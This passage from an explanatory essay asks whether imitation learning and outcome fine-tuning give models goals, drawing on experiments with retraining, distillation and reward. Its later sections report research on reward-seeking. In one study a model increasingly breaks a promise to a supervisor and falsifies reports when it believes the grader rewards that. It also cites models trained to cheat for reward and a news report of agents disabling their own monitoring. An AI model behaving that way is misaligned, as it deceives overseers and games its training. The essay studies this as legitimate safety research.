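The new policy takes each action $a$ in situation $s$ as often as the old policy took that action there in the games it won. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to a policy with the highest possible chance of success.

The theorem assumes a game of limited length with a fixed start and a finite number of situations and actions. The player must see everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, and the game must end in either success or failure. Each round of retraining must also reproduce the successful games exactly, which a real network can only approximate.

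Finally, the original policy must give every action at least some probability in every situation. An action that starts at zero stays at zero, however useful it would be, because it never appears in a winning game. The demonstrators' habits can also survive in a less obvious way. For a game with a single choice, the proof gives the formula

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, P(R = 1 \mid a)^k.$$

If two actions are equally likely to succeed, the last factor is the same for both, so the model still chooses between them in the same ratio as its demonstrators did.

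The researchers tried repeated retraining on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games, then had it produce moves that players make in games they go on to win. It always moved first, against an opponent that moved at random, and they retrained it twice on these games. A win counted as 1 and a draw as a half.

| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
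|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, moving first | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Average score, moving second | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Incoherence, moving first | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| Incoherence, moving second | 6.06 | 5.20 | 5.68 |

The network played better after retraining, even when it moved second. Its incoherence, measured as the KL divergence between its choices when asked to win and its ordinary choices, fell after the first round but rose after the second. That rise is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence eventually disappears. But it makes it harder to attribute the better scores to reduced incoherence, especially because the team did not train a comparison network for longer on the original games.

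### Corrections for language models

Developers now train language models in similar ways, mostly to deal with compounding errors. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts DAgger for agents that fix software bugs. A smaller model starts the task, and a stronger one takes over at a random point and finishes it. In one example, the smaller model spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the stronger model took over and fixed it. The researchers trained the smaller model only on the stronger model's part of each run, and only if the repaired program passed its tests. Models trained this way fixed 14 per cent more bugs at 7 billion parameters, and 13 per cent more at 32 billion, than models trained to imitate the stronger model's complete runs.

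Lauffer and colleagues found that training a real agent on its own successes, as the theorem recommends, could substantially reduce its performance, even when they kept only runs that passed the tests. Some successful runs included long loops in which the model read one file after another. Because these loops contained so many nearly identical actions, they had an outsized effect on training, and the model learned to loop more. The team therefore removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

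In *on-policy distillation*, a student model answers a question, and a stronger teacher model calculates the probability of each token in the answer, given the text before it. Training then corrects the student at every token by moving its probabilities towards the teacher's. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, about 150 training steps raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 60 to 70 per cent. The company estimates that reaching the same score by imitating more of a teacher's answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

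This teacher is more capable than the student but has no access to hidden context, and the student's text can mislead it. In one of the company's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and ignored the fact that they would melt. The teacher penalized the words that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. On its own, the teacher answered the question correctly. An expert in counterfactual teaching would have given the right answer even after the mistaken reasoning, because its knowledge doesn't depend on what the learner has said.

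### A teacher that has seen the answer

*On-policy self-distillation* is a closer counterpart to counterfactual teaching, because the teacher is a copy of the student that has also seen the solution. In the procedure described in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the student attempts a problem, and both copies then assign probabilities to the next token at every point in that attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Robert and Qader (2026) report in their review, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, that the original version of the method matched or beat a common reinforcement learning method on mathematics while generating far fewer tokens. They warn that such scores are fragile, since a contest like AIME has only thirty questions.

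Later results were less favourable. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher full solutions while it corrected a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40 per cent. Reinforcement learning without such a teacher raised the score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0.

Kim and colleagues trace the fall to the loss of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". On 100 fairly hard problems, the model used these words about 183 times per answer when it worked alone, and about 9 times when it could see the solution. These words often appear where a model rechecks what it has written and tries something else. A teacher that can see the solution has little need for them, so a student that copies it learns to make fewer second attempts, even though the student still needs to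 make them.

Kim and colleagues came close to testing the effect of hidden context directly, which the earlier studies of snowballing errors had not done. They trained two copies of the model on 800 correct answers each. The model had written one set with the solutions in view and the other without them. The copy trained on answers written with the solutions in view scored 20.2 on AIME 2024, and the other scored 51.0. Both sets were correct, so the difference must come from how the answers were written. But the answers written with the solutions in view were also about one-sixth as long as the others, and the researchers measured only scores, not how often each copy built on its own wrong guesses.

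Robotics researchers had already found that correction by a better-informed expert can fail to teach a learner the actions it needs to gather information. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which the teacher sees every neighbouring square and the student sees only the three in front of it. The student has to turn to look around, but the teacher never needs to turn, so the student can't learn to turn by copying it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a similar example with several doors, one of which needs a code. The expert knows that the best prize is behind another door and goes straight to it. The student doesn't know which door that is and never sees anyone enter the code.

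Counterfactual teaching, too, can teach only the actions an informed expert would choose. That is enough in the bandit, where every pull also provides information. But if the best first step at the drawer is a light tug to find out whether it is locked, the method can't teach that step, because an expert who already knows has no reason to take it.

One solution is to train the teacher to act only on information that the student could also get from its own view. Mammadov and colleagues do this and report that it greatly reduces the gap between teacher and student. For language models, Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which the student scored 63.0 on a Chinese examination benchmark when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had seen only the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints about the steps.

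In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had more success with agents that use software tools. They showed the teacher model which actions a stronger model had taken, and one of their two methods penalized the teacher for differing too much from what the student would do. Both methods also rewarded success, so the improvement did not come from imitation alone.

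The padlock experiment is better evidence that retraining reduces self-delusion than these language model experiments are, because only it measured whether the model became better at predicting the results of its own actions. However, it used a very small network and an artificial game.

### Correct beliefs and the pursuit of a goal

An imitator can lose its false beliefs about its own actions without gaining a goal. The padlock network became much better at predicting whether the lock would open, but hardly any better at opening it. In counterfactual teaching, the learner's loss depends on how well it predicts the expert, not on how often its own pulls are rewarded. A goal can also exist alongside false beliefs. For example, a gambler who wrongly believes a slot machine is due to pay out still wants the money.

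Correcting an imitator's beliefs can nevertheless make it look more as if it has a goal. A deluded imitator may keep pulling at a locked drawer for an hour. Once it has learned that its own pulls aren't evidence that the drawer is unlocked, after a few failed pulls it fetches the key, as the informed people in the recordings did. It then finds a way round the obstacle, like William James's Romeo, although it was still trained only to predict those people.

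Retraining the model on winning card games corrects its false prediction about who will play the later cards, but it also means that the model learns only from games that were won. The model comes to open with a diamond because diamond openings led to wins, even though most of the winners it first imitated had opened with a heart.

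## Whether training on outcomes turns copied persistence into a goal

In *outcome fine-tuning*, developers take a model that learned by imitation, let it act, and strengthen what it did in the attempts that turned out well. A simple form is to discard the failed attempts and train the model to imitate the rest, such as the card games it won. Developers can also use reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model may retry partly because retrying worked in training, so its demonstrators' goals may no longer fully explain its persistence.

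### The argument for conversion

One could argue that this training turns copied persistence into the pursuit of a goal:

1. Outcome fine-tuning strengthens actions because of where they led.
2. A system that learned an action because of where it led has a goal of its own.
3. So a model that keeps trying after outcome fine-tuning is pursuing a goal of its own.

The second premise is a rough version of Butlin's condition, and anyone who thinks having a goal depends on how a system works now will reject it. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because the training may have strengthened some of the model's actions without changing its retrying. Even if the model did learn to retry because of the results, the premises don't establish which result it is pursuing.

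Suppose developers fine-tune the drawer clone with a reward of 1 whenever a sensor registers that the drawer is open. This might only strengthen the copied habit, so that the robot pulls the drawer and fetches the key more reliably but still only responds to what it sees. It might instead produce a robot that pursues the task result, an open drawer, or one that pursues the reward and so tries to make the sensor register an open drawer.

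All three robots earn the same reward as long as the sensor works. Only the one that pursues the reward would have a reason to trigger the sensor by hand. In a devaluation test, the robot that pursues the task result would stop, but the one with the sharper habit would not.

Training a system on an outcome does not always lead it to pursue that outcome. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. It ran right because running right had led to the coin, which seems enough to meet Butlin's condition, yet it would have been wrong to conclude that the program wanted the coin.

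### A diamond pickaxe in ten minutes

Baker and colleagues tried outcome fine-tuning on their cloned Minecraft players in 2022. The model had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. It received a reward for each item on the way there, such as logs, a crafting table and iron, with larger rewards for items near the end. Training ran for about 1.3 million episodes. The result depended heavily on where the model started:

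| Starting point | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random network | Almost no reward; never learned to gather logs reliably |
| Clone of players in web videos | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
| The same clone after more imitation of early-game videos | Iron pickaxes in over 80 per cent of episodes, diamonds in almost 20 per cent, diamond pickaxes in 2.5 per cent |
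| The same early-game clone, without a penalty for leaving the imitated policy | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables; progress stalled after 100,000 episodes |

Human players with the same objective made iron pickaxes in 57 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in 15 per cent and made diamond pickaxes in 12 per cent. The trained model succeeded more often than they did at every step except making diamond pickaxes.

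Reward can strengthen only what a model does, and the random network almost never did anything that earned a reward. Models first trained to imitate people made attempts that could be rewarded. The model trained to imitate web videos probably failed to learn to smelt iron because it was very unlikely to smelt anything itself, even though it had trained on recordings of people using furnaces, so reward had little to strengthen.

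The penalty mattered because a copied skill can disappear before it earns any reward. While the model was still learning to gather logs, smelting brought no reward, and only the penalty protected whatever tendency to smelt the model had picked up from people. Once the model had iron ore and a furnace, smelting earned a reward, which strengthened a behaviour that had until then survived because people did it.

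A penalty of this kind also makes it possible to calculate how much of the final behaviour is still copied. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the usual objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\, r(x, y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ in situation $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and the second term measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from it. A smaller $c$ gives the reward more weight. The best policy for this objective is

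$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/c}.$$

The first factor comes from the demonstrators and the second from the outcomes. For example, after a failed pull at a locked drawer, a clone might pull again with probability 0.9 and fetch the key with probability 0.1, where only fetching the key earns the reward of 1. The best policy then fetches the key 45 per cent of the time with $c = 0.5$ and 86 per cent of the time with $c = 0.25$, and otherwise pulls again. Those remaining pulls are still copied persistence, and they remain only because the penalty keeps the policy close to the demonstrators' behaviour.

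The Minecraft results do not show what the trained model was pursuing. Every item earned its own reward, so the model might have been pursuing the pickaxe or whichever item came next, or it might have had no goal, with each step triggering another habit that the rewards had strengthened. Baker and colleagues report that it explored caves, mined in efficient patterns and burned its wooden pickaxes as fuel once it was making iron tools. Human players may do all of these things, so the model may have copied them rather than worked them out from the reward. A devaluation test would have helped, but the model couldn't take instructions, so the testers would have had to teach it through experience that diamonds were now worthless.

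*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) describes a program that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, using reinforcement learning and no human recordings, so it did not copy its persistence from human demonstrators. Its controls were simpler than a mouse and keyboard.

### Cloning only the successes

Imitating only successful attempts falls on the boundary between imitation and training on outcomes. The training procedure is ordinary behavioural cloning, but someone has already chosen the recordings by their results. Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data Is Reinforcement Learning* that this approximates reinforcement learning.

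Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that whoever made the recordings produces a whole attempt $\tau$, let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the learner's probability of producing it, and let $R(\tau)$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The learner's success rate is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\, \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\, R(\tau).$$

Any positive number $x$ is at least $1 + \log x$. Applying this to the fraction gives

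$$J(\theta) \geq \sum_\tau q(\tau) R(\tau) \log p_\theta(\tau) + \text{constant}.$$

The sum on the right counts only successes, and making it larger is the same as cloning them, so cloning the successes raises a lower bound on the learner's success rate. If the learner produced the attempts itself, so that $p_\theta = q$, the first small step of training goes in the same direction as a step of basic reinforcement learning. The bound loosens as the learner's behavior moves away from that of whoever produced the attempts, and Qin and Springenberg propose reweighting the attempts to tighten it.

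Choosing recordings by their results can create persistence that the demonstrators did not have. Suppose each pull opens the drawer one time in four, and half the people give up after two failed pulls while the other half continue until it opens. A clone of all the recordings gives up half the time after two failures. If the developers keep only the recordings in which the drawer opened, they remove everyone who gave up. Every remaining person who failed twice pulled a third time, so a clone of these recordings never gives up after two failures.

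The demonstrators' goals alone cannot explain why this clone is so stubborn, because half the demonstrators were not stubborn. The clone persists partly because the third pulls in the kept recordings led to an open drawer. But the selection also removed every recording of someone who sensibly walked away from a locked drawer, so the clone has no example of when to stop. It may tug for an hour at a drawer that will never open, which serves its apparent goal less well than giving up would, even though it looks more goal-directed.

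This case meets the second premise of the conversion argument as worded, because the clone learned to pull a third time from where such pulls led. But it doesn't meet Butlin's condition, which requires learning that responds to what follows the system's own outputs, because other people made those pulls. If the developers instead let the clone act and trained it on its own successes, as in the card game, the process would come much closer to meeting the condition. The training step is the same in both cases, so on Butlin's view whether the system gains a goal depends on who made the attempts.

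### Does reinforcement learning select or add?

If reinforcement learning only selects among behaviors a model already has, most of the model's persistence might still come from demonstrators. Language model researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning is limited to this kind of selection.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning selects among options the model already has. They compared three language models with four versions of them trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The original and trained versions ranked different next tokens first at only 1 to 4 per cent of points in an answer, mostly where the original was already uncertain. The trained version's top token ranked about second in the original on average, and it fell outside the original's top five at no more than 0.12 per cent of points.

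The researchers then let the original model write answers and, wherever the two models disagreed, substituted the trained model's choice. Accuracy rose to exactly the trained model's level. This was almost inevitable, because both models always took their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement more or less reproduces the trained model's answer. The control is more informative. Substituting other plausible tokens at random did not help, which shows that the particular choices at those few points mattered.

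Akgül and colleagues also built ReasonMaxxer, a training method that needs less computing. It takes problems that the original model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, finds the points where the model's uncertainty was high, and raises the probability of choices that led to correct answers. With only tens of problems and minutes of computing, it matched or beat full reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests. They call the method "RL-free", but it still trains on outcomes. Its success is therefore evidence against the need for a compute-heavy training procedure, but little evidence against the first premise of the conversion argument.

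Small changes can also have large effects on persistence. A 1,000-token answer would contain between 10 and 40 points of disagreement. Choosing "wait" over "therefore" at one of them could lead a model to recheck a calculation instead of submitting a mistake.

Clay and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can also add behaviour if the reward gives credit for partial progress. They first trained models to produce a line from a film and rewarded only the complete line. A model that initially produced the line 3.5 per cent of the time reached 99.9 per cent. One that started at 0.5 per cent reached only 10 per cent, and one that never produced the line learned nothing. When they rewarded the model that started at 0.5 per cent for coming closer to the line, it reached nearly 50 per cent.

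The researchers then used a problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. The model solved it 3.9 per cent of the time before training and 10.2 per cent after training that rewarded the right answer. Rewarding each of five intermediate steps raised this to 92.2 per cent, and the model combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the reference solution.

This is good evidence that partial credit can make a rare success common, but weaker evidence that it can produce success in a model that never succeeds. The original model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer until it stopped giving it entirely, partial credit helped it relearn some of the steps, but it still never gave the right answer. They also trained and tested on the same single problem, and people who knew its solution chose the steps.

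*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It finds that reinforcement learning shifts how often models use different reasoning strategies, and proves that this can increase or reduce the range of problems they solve within a fixed number of attempts, depending on the conditions. So a model can gain an ability in practice by using an old strategy more often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasizes the starting model and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" in reinforcement learning.

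The conversion argument could hold even if training only selects among behaviors a model already has. Natural selection also works only on existing variants, yet pumping blood is still the heart's function. Butlin's criterion is why training kept an action, so a copied action can qualify if training kept it for its results. However, the selection results do limit what conversion could amount to. They suggest that training on final answers alone mostly changes which copied ways of persisting a model uses, and rarely gives it one that it had no tendency to use.

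### Habits that spread by association

The first premise of the conversion argument has an exception: training can also strengthen actions that contributed nothing to the result. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. For training that keeps only successes, the change in the share of attempts that show a trait is

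$$\Delta T = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, s)}{\mathbb{E}[R]},$$

where $s$ is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and $\mathrm{Cov}(R, s)$ measures how strongly the trait goes together with success. The equation contains nothing about whether the trait *caused* the success.

Suppose a clone retries in half its attempts at the drawer, and succeeds in 60 per cent of those attempts and 20 per cent of the others. Retries then occur in 75 per cent of the successes, so one round of retraining on the successes raises retrying from 50 to 75 per cent. Suppose the clone also taps the drawer, a habit copied from the people who tended to retry. It taps in 80 per cent of attempts with a retry and 20 per cent of those without. The same retraining raises tapping from 50 to 65 per cent, even though tapping doesn't help open the drawer.

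*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes an experiment that rewarded a model for the quality of its actions and varied how strongly a trait correlated with that quality. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, much as the equation predicted. A trait could not spread if none of the model's actions showed it.

Training can strengthen a habit even when the habit is not correlated with success. Clay and colleagues gave a model random rewards while it trained on 100 mathematics problems, and its scores on mathematics tests rose. They explain that a model produces its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive most of the random rewards. This model was already strong at mathematics, so reinforcing what it usually did improved its scores. The same training lowered another model's score on a set of school mathematics problems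 from 86 to about 32 per cent.

Persistence may increase during outcome fine-tuning even if it doesn't help, either because it accompanies something that does or because it was common at the start. To check whether it helped, developers could compare the trained model with a copy that received the same number of rewards at random.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, extends this way of thinking to a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers report checking it on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could show whether a training run favours retrying and which pressure is responsible, but not whether retrying has become a goal, because researchers have to decide what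 counts as a trait before measuring it.

The online essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to support the hypothesis that the more varied the training, the more likely an AI model is to end up seeking reward. Seeking reward can work in many more environments than a narrower habit can.

A hypothetical example shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose that in each round of training, a strategy that works doubles its odds against one that does not. Each environment has a habit that works only there, such as pulling drawers. Reasoning about what earns reward works in every environment but starts out 1,000 times rarer than any of these habits. If all 20 rounds take place in one environment, the local habit and reward-seeking both double 20 times, so reward-seeking stays 1,000 times rarer. If the developers spread the 20 rounds evenly over ten environments,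 each habit doubles only twice while reward-seeking doubles 20 times, making it about 262 times as common as any of them.

The calculation assumes that what a model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over fully to the others. A commenter on the essay notes this condition and adds that thinking explicitly about reward may also help a model discover good strategies faster, even if it starts with poor ones.

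### Does the model pursue its grader's approval?

A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A program that steered a boat in circles to score points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that solves a problem honestly because it expects the grader to catch cheating is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

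The longer paper on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes how the researchers changed what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the grader has more influence on the model than users do.

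The documents had to describe both parties' preferences, because in early experiments that described only one party's, models sometimes inferred that the others liked the same style. The documents also left out how AI models responded to these preferences, because a model might otherwise have imitated the models it read about. This precaution makes the experiment unusually relevant to copied persistence.

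Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks. As the run went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over each of the other three, while its preferences among those three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear against all three on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the evidence from the other two sets was mixed.

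Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

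| Stage of the run | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The promise experiment helps separate the three possible products of outcome fine-tuning. A model with only a strong habit of finishing tasks should break its promise about equally often in both cases, and so should a model whose main goal was finished code. But the late model's persistence depended on what it believed the grader would reward. When it believed the grader preferred honesty, it usually stopped at the obstacle. This is much better evidence that the model was pursuing approval than a count of its attempts would be.

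But approval-seeking may itself have begun as copied behaviour. People who take examinations often work out what the examiner wants, and many such people appear in the training text. The early model already had a slight tendency to seek the grader's approval, and reinforcement learning may have selected and strengthened that tendency.

Højmark and colleagues' own checks show that a model can acquire such an aim without further reinforcement learning. They instructed an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to act on behalf of users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They kept the runs that served the chosen party, removed the instruction, and trained three copies of the model to imitate these runs, one for each party. On short programming tasks, each copy then favoured its own party over the others. On the three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to serve users still slightly favoured the grader,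 which the researchers attribute to weak training and the original model's existing preferences.

They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results come from one training run of an older model, before the safety training that a released model would receive. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the trend, including that later versions of the model might have absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for it. Their definition does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

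*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the result by applying the method to a different model, Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect. The Olmo training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, which would fit the hypothesis about variety, but one course project cannot establish that. So far, the evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but does not show that it usually does.

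Such training could also favour aims other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do equally well in training, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

### Who could accept the conclusion?

Butlin could accept that outcome fine-tuning gives a cloned model a goal, because the model has learned some of its behaviour from the results of its own actions. He could accept this even if Akgül and colleagues are right that the training only selects, and even if the model acts from habit. But some of the model's persistence would still not serve the new goal, including the extra tapping at the drawer and the useless pulls that remain because of the penalty.

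People who judge goals by present behaviour have less reason to care about the training method. In their view, the late o3 model pursues approval because its behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, and a purely cloned model that behaved the same way would count as pursuing approval too. Højmark and colleagues don't take a position on what it is to have a goal, but their method suits this view because it measures what a model responds to now.

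The two approaches differ most on cases like the program that ran right. Its training history links its behaviour to the coin, but its behaviour suggests it was heading for the end of the level. It would be odd to call the coin the program's own goal if it runs past one, so training history seems better used as evidence about goals than as proof of them.

In October 2026, OpenAI suggested that some misconduct by its agents could be "benign" over-persistence, according to the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. This description does not establish whether the agents copied the persistence or learned it from reward.

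Developers could separate these explanations by training two copies of one cloned model with different rewards. One copy would be rewarded only for opening the drawer, and the other would also be rewarded for recognizing a locked drawer and leaving it alone. If both later kept struggling with a jammed window, their persistence would probably be copied. If only the first did, the difference would have to come from the rewards, since both copies had the same demonstrators. Developers could then change the first copy's beliefs about the grader to find out whether it wanted the window open or the approval for opening it.
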